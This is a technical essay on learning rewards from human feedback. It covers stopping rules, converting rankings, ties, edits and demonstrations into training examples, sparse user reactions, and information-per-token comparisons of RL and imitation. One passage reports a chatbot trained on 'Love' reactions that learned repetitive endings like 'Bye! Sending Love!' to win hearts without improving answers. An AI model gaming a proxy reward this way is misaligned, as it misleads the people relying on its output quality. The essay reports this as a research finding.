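A small amount of information about a rare danger can be just as valuable. Suppose an answer has a 99 per cent chance of earning one point and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, while declining to answer earns nothing.

| Situation | Uncertainty in bits | Value of perfect information in points |
|---|---|---|
| A short, correct answer is available | 1 | 0 |
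| The system must choose between correct and short | 1 | 0.5 |
| The answer has a 1% chance of losing 50 points | 0.08 | 0.5 |

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this distinction. In the paper's example, a robot collecting food has two plausible best routes. Both include a cherry and neither includes a pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, making two requests instead of four. In general, the method finds the two plausible ways of behaving whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then makes the request that provides the most information about that difference.

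They tested it on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, one robot's loss of reward was 2.4 with this method, compared with 13.3 when the learner maximised information about the whole reward function and 11.8 when it asked at random. For a second robot, the losses were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Results on standard movement tasks were more mixed, and the method did worse than random requests on a few. It also took about 40 hours to run in the corridor tests, while the alternatives took two or three.

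Lindner and colleagues warn that a method focused on one environment may not learn a reward function that works elsewhere. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a learner that chooses the question whose answer should bring the reward functions it still considers possible closest to agreement in the situations where it will use them. It can therefore ask questions in a simulator while measuring agreement on a real robot's routes. The method was up to 85 per cent better than ordinary information gain at learning reward functions that transferred to new settings.

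### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that the learner should stop making requests exactly when the best request's information gain is less than its cost, with both measured in bits. The rule is sensible but can stop the learner too early, because it doesn't account for how a surprising response could make later requests more useful.

Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure that the order is A, B, C, D and divides the other 10 per cent equally among the 18 orders in which A is not the best. The annotator never errs. The most informative comparison, such as A with B, provides 0.353 bits on average. If each comparison costs the equivalent of 0.4 bits, a learner that considers only the next comparison would stop. But there is a one in 15 chance that B would win, leaving 12 equally likely orders. Finding the right one would provide another 3.585 bits at an average cost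 of 1.47. When that possibility is included, asking is worth about 0.09 bits more than stopping.

The value of perfect information is a safer basis for deciding to stop. If learning the whole truth would be worth less than the cost of one more annotation, no series of annotations can be worth its cost, as Fletcher and Stevenson note. The learner that can answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" should therefore stop at once, although a full bit of uncertainty remains.

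Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar rule for robots, based on regret, which is the reward lost by not behaving in the best possible way. They measure it as

(best reward − learned reward) / (best reward − random reward),

so 0 means the best possible behaviour and 1 means no better than random. The learner draws reward functions from its belief and calculates the regret of its current behaviour under each. It stops when it is confident that at least 95 per cent of the belief gives a regret below a chosen limit. In a study with 11 people, this rule needed demonstrations in 22 to 25 per cent of the possible states, while two simpler rules needed 45 to 69 per cent. People's ratings of the resulting behaviour did not differ significantly.

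In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues extended the test to four formats. They simulated feedback in 5-by-5 grids, with 20 random runs, up to 15 demonstrations and up to 40 annotations in each of the other formats. The learner didn't choose its requests. They compared three stopping rules.

- The regret rule was the same as Trinh and colleagues', with limits from 0.1 to 1.5.
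- The entropy rule stopped once uncertainty about the reward function had fallen by a set share of the range seen in calibration runs, from 5 to 60 per cent.
- The convergence rule stopped when the learned behaviour had not changed for one to five annotations.

The table gives each rule's F1 score, averaged over its settings. A score of 1 means the rule always stops when feedback is sufficient and never before.

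| Format | Regret rule | Entropy rule | Convergence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Emergency stops | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Larian and colleagues favour the regret rule because a learner can behave well while remaining very uncertain about the reward function. Their results for different formats support this. Comparisons reduced entropy faster than corrections did, but corrections reduced regret faster. With demonstrations, the upper estimate of regret fell almost to zero after four annotations, although much of the uncertainty remained.

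The scores probably exaggerate the regret rule's advantage. Entropy fell on average by only about 25 per cent or less, so seven of the entropy rule's twelve settings required more certainty than the learner usually reached. Some of the regret rule's settings were odd as well, since a limit above 1 allows behaviour worse than random. The regret rule was reliable only for demonstrations, and it did slightly worse than the convergence rule for emergency stops.

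A regret rule also protects only against losses in the environments it considers. Before the handrail is installed, the robot at the bridge would calculate zero regret for taking the detour and stop asking, even though it doesn't know whether the person minds if it falls. To avoid this, the robot has to calculate regret for the bridge both with and without the handrail.

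## Turning annotations into training examples

Before training, a developer converts each annotation into records called training examples. One annotation may yield none, one or dozens. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its total loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions conflict with the examples.

| Training example | Usual source | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An output labelled yes or no | Binary feedback | −ln of the probability the model gives to that label |
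| A preferred and a rejected output | Comparison | −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred output's reward and r₂ the other's |
| A ranked list | Ranking | −ln of the Plackett-Luce probability of the order |
| An original and an edited output | Correction | As for a comparison, with the edited output preferred |
| A prompt and a target output | Demonstration | −ln of the probability that the model writes the target |

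Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the loss for a pair is the negative natural log of the probability that the exponential rule gives to the annotator's choice when β is 1. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Unlike the other rows, the last row trains the language model itself to imitate the target, without a reward function. The loss is a sum over the target's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta left the prompt's tokens out of this sum for its Llama 3 language models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

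Developers can convert the same responses in other ways. In INQUIRE, Fitzgerald and colleagues turn every response into a set of accepted outputs and a set of rejected ones. Each output has a weight of exp(β × reward), and the probability of the response is the accepted outputs' share of the total weight. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses simpler records, each either a scored output or a pair of outputs.

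| Format | Accepted and rejected sets in INQUIRE | Record in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of one output | "Yes" accepts the output and rejects all others; "no" does the reverse | The output with a rating from 1 to 10, trained with squared error |
| Comparison | Accepts the chosen output, rejects the other | The same pair |
| Correction | Accepts the corrected output, rejects the original | The same pair |
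| Demonstration | Accepts the demonstrated output, rejects all others | The demonstration preferred to random behaviour |

The simulations behind the right-hand column used the same expert behaviour for corrections and demonstrations, and the two formats differed only in the rejected half of each pair.

The size of a record is a poor guide to how much information it carries. Suppose INQUIRE considers 100 outputs that are equally likely to be the best, and the teacher never errs. A "yes" to one output rejects the other 99 and provides 6.64 bits, while a "no" accepts the other 99 and provides 0.0145 bits.

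### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of the answers A, B, C and D contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36. Some of these pairs add no information, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Six unrelated comparisons have 64 possible sets of results and could provide six bits. Only 24 sets of results are consistent with a ranking of four answers, so an error-free ranking provides at most 4.585 bits. For nine answers, the maximum is 18.47 bits.

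Splitting a ranking of four answers into six pairs double counts some of the information, which is visible in the loss. If a reward model gives all four answers the same score, its loss is log₂ 24, or 4.585 bits, on the ranked list, but a total of six bits on the six pairs. Training on the list avoids the double counting because it keeps the ranking as a single record. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) covers both approaches.

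Splitting a ranking into pairs also multiplies mistakes. If an annotator misreads the best of four answers and ranks it last, three of the six pairs will be wrong. With nine answers, eight of the 36 pairs would be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a problem with overlapping pairs that OpenAI encountered when training InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in that pass.

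The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scored each answer once, and the average loss over the pairs counted as one item in the batch. A batch had 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. This method took less computation and made the model more accurate on new comparisons, although a second pass through the data still caused overfitting.

Averaging also changes how much each ranking counts. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) points out that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate the loss. If every pair had equal weight, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, but with averaging they count the same. Neither weighting matches the difference in information, since the ranking of nine can carry about four times as much.

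The training set had 33,207 prompts with rankings. If every ranking had four answers, they would produce 199,000 pairs carrying at most 152,000 bits. With nine answers each, they would produce 1.2 million pairs carrying at most 613,000 bits. Going from four answers to nine therefore multiplies the number of pairs by six, but the maximum information by only about four.

Other formats can also produce several training examples from one annotation. OpenAI made several examples from one written instruction by inserting different sets of sample questions and answers. In *HelpSteer3*, the examples for training an editing model include the reviewers' comments in every possible order, to teach the model that the order doesn't matter. An edit based on three comments can therefore appear six times.

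### What happens to ties

InstructGPT's annotators could rank answers as equal, and the labelling interface encouraged this when the quality was similar. The researchers dropped these ties before training. An annotator who ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last therefore produces five training pairs, and one who ranks all four answers equal produces none.

A tie is evidence that two answers are close in value. With ties allowed, four answers have 75 possible orderings instead of 24, which raises the maximum information from 4.585 to 6.23 bits. Dropping ties can also distort the learned reward. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 45 prefer answer A, 15 prefer answer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 75 per cent of the time, and at a β of 1 the estimated reward gap is 1.10 points. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A wins 65 per cent of the time and the gap is 0.62.

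Some developers go further and discard close calls as well. Llama 3's annotators marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and Meta trained only on the top two levels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* excludes pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. This makes sense because annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but it also makes annotators look more decisive in the training data than they really are.

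### Learning from approvals without pairs

Suppose an annotator gives binary feedback on each of four answers. If the training method needs pairs, the developer can match every approved answer with every rejected one. This produces four pairs if the annotator approves two answers, but none if the annotator approves all four, because there are no rejected answers to match.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the unknowns are the order of the answers and how many are acceptable, and all 120 combinations are equally likely.

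| Answers approved | Pairs | Bits in the four labels | Bits about the order, kept by the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or all four | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| One or three | 3 | 4.32 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 4.91 | 2.58 |

In every row, the conversion loses the 2.32 bits about how many answers are acceptable.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conversion with a loss that works on single labelled outputs. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

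1. Calculate r, the log of how much more likely the model is to write this answer than it was before training.
2. Estimate the reference point z₀, which represents how far the model has drifted in general. For this, pair each prompt in the batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the same log ratio over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.
3. For a desirable answer, calculate the loss as λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))). For an undesirable one, use λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))).

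In this formula, β controls how quickly the loss levels off and doesn't measure the annotator's reliability. The reference point prevents the model from reducing the loss just by making all answers more likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for uneven numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1 when there is one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones.

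The loss also levels off for examples that are very easy or very hard for the model. This limits the effect of some wrong labels, because a mislabelled answer often looks like a very hard example. It can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs, by splitting each comparison into two examples and labelling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. This doubles the number of examples without adding information, and it can add false labels, since the loser may also be a good answer. They call the assumption behind these labels naive. Even so, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

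They also checked whether KTO benefited from having both answers in each pair. In one test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for DPO trained on all the pairs. KTO did no worse with far fewer examples, though the margin of error, about 3.6 points, is too large to show that it did better. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90 per cent of the desirable answers.

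However, all these labels came from preference data sets. A real user who clicks "thumbs down" is judging a single answer, and may have a very different standard from the next user. It is also unclear which loss works best for single labels. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a variant that fixes the reference point at zero. One of the two was clearly better on each data set, but which one varied.

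### Inventing a rejected output for a demonstration

A demonstration doesn't include a rejected output. Training by imitation doesn't need one, but a developer who wants to store the demonstration as a pair has to create the rejected output.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* pairs demonstrations with random behaviour, which worked better there than other poor attempts at the task. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use alternatives that are closer to the demonstration. When a person guides a robot arm along a path, their method bends the path slightly with smooth random noise and records the original as better than the bent version.

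The choice matters because the pair can only teach the learner about differences between its two halves. Suppose the demonstration is "Cyril Ramaphosa".

- Against a string of random words, it shows that the annotator prefers an answer to nonsense. If the learner was already 99.9 per cent sure of this, the expected gain is 0.011 bits.
- Against "Jacob Zuma", it shows that correctness matters.
- Against "President Cyril Ramaphosa", it may show nothing true at all, since the annotator might like both equally.

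A close alternative is more informative than a distant one if it is worse, but that is less safe to assume. Small deviations from a good path usually make a robot's movement worse, so Mehta and Losey's assumption is reasonable for their tasks. It would be riskier for text, because the same idea can be worded in many equally good ways.

The developer also decides how many alternatives to generate. One demonstration yields ten training examples if the developer generates ten bent versions of its path. Mehta and Losey use the number of alternatives to control how much weight each feedback format gets.

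Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so OpenAI shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. This uses demonstrations in reward learning without inventing any outputs.

### Three uses for one correction

People often correct a model's output for their own purposes, for example when they fix an email that a writing assistant drafted. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show that one such edit can yield three kinds of training example.

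- A target, in which the model learns to write the edited text.
- A pair, with the edited text preferred to the draft.
- A cost, in which the draft gets a number for how much the user changed. A second model learns to predict this number, and the writing model then trains to keep it low.

If the user leaves the draft unchanged, the effect of the record depends on how it is used in training. The cost is zero, which counts in the draft's favour. The target is the model's own draft. The pair contains the same text twice, so its loss is ln 2 whatever the model's parameters are, and training on it changes nothing.

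Training a model to imitate edited text works best when people edit thoroughly. If they fix only part of a bad draft, the model learns to write partly fixed drafts, and Misra and colleagues' bound on its error includes a term that more data does not remove. Training on pairs of drafts and edits assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft, which is still true after a partial edit. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for pairs instead depends on how well the drafts and edits cover the kinds of text the trained model might write.

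They tested this with a language model playing a user who had a hidden list of preferences, such as a brief style and a professional greeting. A thorough version of the user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a partial version dealt with only some of the preferences at a time. The training sets contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The table shows how much the thorough user then had to edit 200 new drafts, as a share of the draft's length.

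| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Targets and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Each column comes from a single set of edits, so the differences within it are due to the conversion and the loss. Training on targets helped little with summaries when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Using both kinds of record was far better than using either alone for summaries, but not for emails. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping several trained models and gradually switching to the one whose drafts needed the least editing. This was never the best option, but its worst-case shortfall was the smallest by a narrow margin. They didn't test the cost records,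 and real users may edit less consistently than a simulated one.

For Llama 3, Meta stores some corrections as part of a ranking. After choosing the better of two answers, an annotator may improve it, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The resulting ranking, edited > chosen > rejected, contains three pairs. The edited answer is almost certain to rank first, because the annotator changed it to improve it, so the ranking provides little more information than the one bit from the original comparison. Anything else the learner can gain is in the content of the edit.

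*HelpSteer3* has separate sets of targets and pairs. The targets come from edits of 14,461 responses and train a model to revise a response based on comments. But this model often returned the original unchanged. The researchers suspect that copying was an easy way to reduce the loss, since the human editors had kept most of the text, especially at the start. To address this, they made pairs based on 3,274 responses. The preferred response in each pair is a good edit, and the rejected one is an unchanged copy in half of the pairs and an edit that ignored the comments in the other half.

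Pairs suit this problem because text before the first change is identical in both responses and cancels out in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on the change and what follows it. Imitation training counts every token in its loss, including those the model would have got right by copying.

### Which outputs and prompts the data set covers

A data set's coverage is the range of situations and outputs it contains. Binary feedback, comparisons and rankings can only label outputs the annotator sees, which usually come from a model. If every answer names Jacob Zuma, ranking them cannot add an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa.

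A reward model trained on other rankings might still recognise the right answer, but only if the language model produces it. In Llama 3's training, the language model writes 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best one as a target for imitation. If the language model names Ramaphosa once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 30 will include that name only about 3 per cent of the time.

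Meta takes the two answers in each comparison from different models to cover a wider range of answers. It also collects new comparisons after each round of training and uses mainly the latest ones for DPO, so that the pairs resemble the current model's answers.

Demonstrations can introduce answers that the model would never have produced. But they don't show which of the model's own mistakes are serious, and repeated demonstrations from one starting point add little. A correction shows both a real mistake and a better alternative, but it usually stays close to the original response. Editors may also never see the worst mistakes. For example, *HelpSteer3* excluded responses that most reviewers had called unhelpful, because these needed a complete rewrite. It also excluded those that most had called perfect.

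The prompts can also differ between formats. In the InstructGPT data, annotators wrote 89 per cent of the prompts for demonstrations but only 20 per cent of those for rankings, and customers wrote the rest. Comparing the two data sets would therefore confuse the effect of the format with the effect of the prompts.

### When users choose whether to respond

Unlike paid annotators, who respond because they are asked to, users of a finished product choose whether to click a thumb or a heart, and very few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, rated about 0.6 per cent of the system's responses, and that these ratings came from 2 per cent of conversations.

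*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one. At that rate, the presence or absence of a heart carries at most 0.011 bits per message on average, compared with up to one bit for a requested yes or no. But the feedback is plentiful and costs nothing to collect. Han and colleagues built a set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent.

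Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a zero, along with any that users had disliked. But users who don't react to a response don't necessarily disapprove of it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but doesn't copy it. Some kinds of response are also more likely to get a reaction than others, whatever their quality. Hearts tended to cluster in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. Users seldom gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests that it should refuse. Filtering the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

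The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Training the chatbot with a large weight on this reward increased hearts by 28 per cent in a live test, but reduced the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without improving the answer.

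Thumbs can be skewed in the opposite direction, because people often give feedback when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system that appeared from user feedback to give good responses 34 per cent of the time, when the corrected figure was 83 per cent. A gap that size would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones.

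KTO's weights can balance approvals and rejections, but they can't show what users who gave no feedback thought. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on post-stratification, a standard statistical method. The analyst divides all the interactions into groups of similar ones, estimates the quality in each group from its feedback, and averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of all interactions. This corrects the estimate when, for example, coding questions draw more feedback than recipes, but on its own it doesn't correct for unhappy programmers responding more often than happy ones.

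## Counting useful information in language-model training

A written demonstration gives a language model a training signal at every token. For example, "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" gives five signals if each word is one token. The loss at each token, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the annotator wrote.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
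|---|---|---|
| The | 50% | 1.00 |
| president | 80% | 0.32 |
| is | 90% | 0.15 |
| Cyril | 10% | 3.32 |
| Ramaphosa | 99% | 0.01 |

The losses add up to 4.8 bits, and training makes all five tokens more probable in their places.

With a binary reward, the model writes a complete answer and then receives a 1 or a 0. Suppose 10 per cent of its answers correctly name Ramaphosa. A reward of 1 carries 3.32 bits, as much as the word "Cyril" did, but only one answer in ten receives it. A reward of 0 carries 0.15 bits and doesn't reveal the right name. The average is 0.47 bits per answer, however long the answer is.

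Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which turn rewards into updates in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
3. Make every token more probable in answers with a positive advantage, and less probable in answers with a negative one.

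If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25. Every token in the right answer gets the same weight, including tokens that had nothing to do with its success. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### Bits per output and bits per token

The information in a binary reward is at most its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is now the model's success rate.

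| Success rate | Bits per output, at most | Chance that 32 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 3% |

A success rate of 99 per cent also gives 0.081 bits, because failures are then as rare as successes are at 1 per cent. Problems are most informative when the model solves them about half the time.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that ordinary text carries up to 16 bits of information per token when a model starts its initial training, and about 3 bits near the end. For reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, where one attempt can run to more than 10,000 tokens, the estimate is under 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or more may need a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the estimate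 to a millionth of a bit per token. Marks for partial success would raise the maximum, but according to the essay, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from them.

### Why small updates can be enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this kind of count to explain why reinforcement learning needs few trained parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.

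The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier work had found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, far more than the rewards carried. Training only the adapter worked as well as training the whole model.

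Demonstrations would need much more capacity. The article estimates that typical training text carries about one bit per token, so 320,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would carry 320 million bits. Memorising them would take that much capacity, but learning only what helps on new prompts should take less. In the company's imitation experiments, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

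The article also gives a proof of the limit for reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient update is G = S × A, where A is the advantage and S is the change that would make the output more probable. S depends only on the model and the output that the model itself wrote. Given the history of training so far, S therefore carries no information about the reward function θ, and

I(G;θ) ≤ H(A).

This follows from the data processing inequality, because multiplying the advantage A by something unrelated to θ cannot add information about θ. If A can take B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits per output, regardless of model size.

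The actual amount of useful information can be far below the limit. Suppose four attempts at a maths problem end in 72, 72, 68 and 68, and the grader marks the first one correct. The other three rewards are then predictable, so they add no information for a learner that can apply the marking rule. The policy-gradient method still needs them, because it uses each reward only to weight the output that received it.

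Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients. A method that also learned to predict how its environment responds could get much more information from each attempt.

### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, multiplies a few trained numbers by fixed random matrices and shares the result across the model's layers, so an update can have as few as one parameter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, 7,500 school-level maths word problems, and tried a range of learning rates for each update size.

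| Training | Accuracy with 13 parameters | Accuracy with 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 95% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 83% | 84% |

The untrained model scored 76 per cent. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, and worked best with at least a million parameters.

A comparison of capacity cannot explain this. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. Both kinds of training could supply far more information than the parameters could store, so the difference must lie in what the parameters stored.

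Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates relevant information from irrelevant detail, but imitation does not. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its answers, and gets 80 per cent of those right but only 40 per cent of the rest. Its average success rate is 60 per cent, so answers with checks score 20 percentage points above average and answers without them 20 points below. Suppose it also starts half of its answers with "First", which has no effect on success. Over many attempts, the updates in favour of checking add up, while those for and against "First" cancel out. An annotator who always does both would teach the model both habits, because the demonstrations don't show which one is useful.

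Morris and colleagues say that reinforcement learning provides less information than imitation but makes more information-dense updates. These claims are compatible because the first is about how many bits the training data provides per output, and the second is about how much of the information stored in the parameters is useful for the task. With the same 208 bits of storage, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points and imitation by 7.

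Expected information gain subtracts out the variation among equally good wordings. The imitation loss adds up every token's surprisal without this subtraction, so the model uses capacity to learn the annotator's phrasing as well as the method of solving the problem.

Several details weaken the evidence for this account.

- The demonstrations came from another source, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. The experiment therefore changed the text as well as the feedback.
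- In a separate set of tests with a different training set-up, the same untrained model is listed at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8. Much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in the way the first test required.
- Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their initial training.
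- All the tasks were mathematical.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already be able to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this. An adapter with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters, trained on 100 problems, matched the accuracy of models trained with full reinforcement learning. The changes were concentrated at a few points where the original model's predictions were uncertain.

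The low bit count is less puzzling if the model already has the ability. Picking one of 1,000 ways of answering that a model can already produce takes at most 10 bits. Teaching it English through rewards alone would take far more bits, and an untrained model would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

### When a denser signal works better

An experiment to test whether the number of bits is itself a handicap should keep the source of the text fixed and change only the feedback. On-policy distillation comes close to this. The model being trained writes its own answers, and a stronger model assesses every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length.

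Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combined on-policy distillation with TinyLoRA. On maths problems, the student models earned about 10 per cent more reward than models trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. A tiny update can therefore benefit from a signal at every token. This suggests that the amount of information is unlikely to explain imitation's poor results in the 13-parameter experiment. More likely explanations are the relevance of that information, or the mismatch between the written solutions and the model's own style.

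Distillation also takes less computing. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a student model reached 70 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning. But distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, and Zhu and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, propose using a single reward per output for models strong enough to discover better behaviour, then using a teacher's token-level feedback to compress that behaviour into another model.

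Ordinary demonstrations can also improve a model far more than reinforcement learning does when the model rarely succeeds or makes the same mistake every time. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a test in which models diagnose faults in computer systems. Training on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on its harder problems from 0.311 to 0.785. In a short pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the original model reached only 0.314. Adding 60 steps after the demonstrations improved results by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, which could be chance, and by 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were identical across attempts. When every attempt at a problem earns the same score, all the advantages are zero, so the model can learn little more from the reward.

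*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on logic problems, using the same number of training sequences for each. Imitation also did better on the trained task here, scoring 97.3 per cent on new problems of the same kind against 90.3 for reinforcement learning, but its gains did not carry over to other reasoning tests. This fits poorly with the Oxford Martin essay's guess that models will learn more narrowly from rewards because rewards provide fewer bits. However, the essay compares rewards with initial training on text about almost everything, while these demonstrations covered only one logic task.

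### Feedback on every step

A person or program can also judge each step of an answer, which seems to supply many more bits than a single judgement at the end. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a computer program that fails its tests. A single "fail" result shows that something is wrong, but not where or why.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the final result can reveal more about the steps than one might expect. Suppose two solutions differ only in their first step, and one earns a point more than the other. The difference must come from that step. Their method searches for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then trains on those as if someone had rated each step. The error in the estimated value of a way of behaving is at most a constant times

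T^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of rated outputs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio of how often the behaviour takes an action in a situation to how often the data contain that action in that situation. Judging only the final result is therefore no harder statistically than judging every step, apart from a factor that grows as a power of T. That factor could still be large, since with 100 steps T^(3/2) is 1,000, and cancelling it would take a million times as much data. However, the bound may be much too pessimistic.

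The result is also weaker for language models. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the data come from a model that takes the best action half the time at each one. If different routes lead to the same situations, C is 2. But for a model that writes one token at a time, each situation includes all the earlier text, so different openings never lead to the same situation, and the data have to cover whole outputs. The best output appears on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of direct preference optimization.

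Their main theorem also assumes a fixed data set. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between judging outcomes and judging steps can be exponential when the learner must instead find good behaviour by trial and error.

### Demonstrations when many answers are correct

The arguments against demonstrations so far concern how a model learns from them. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask how much a better learner could do with the same data. A maths problem may have millions of acceptable solutions, and a demonstration shows one of them without identifying any wrong answers.

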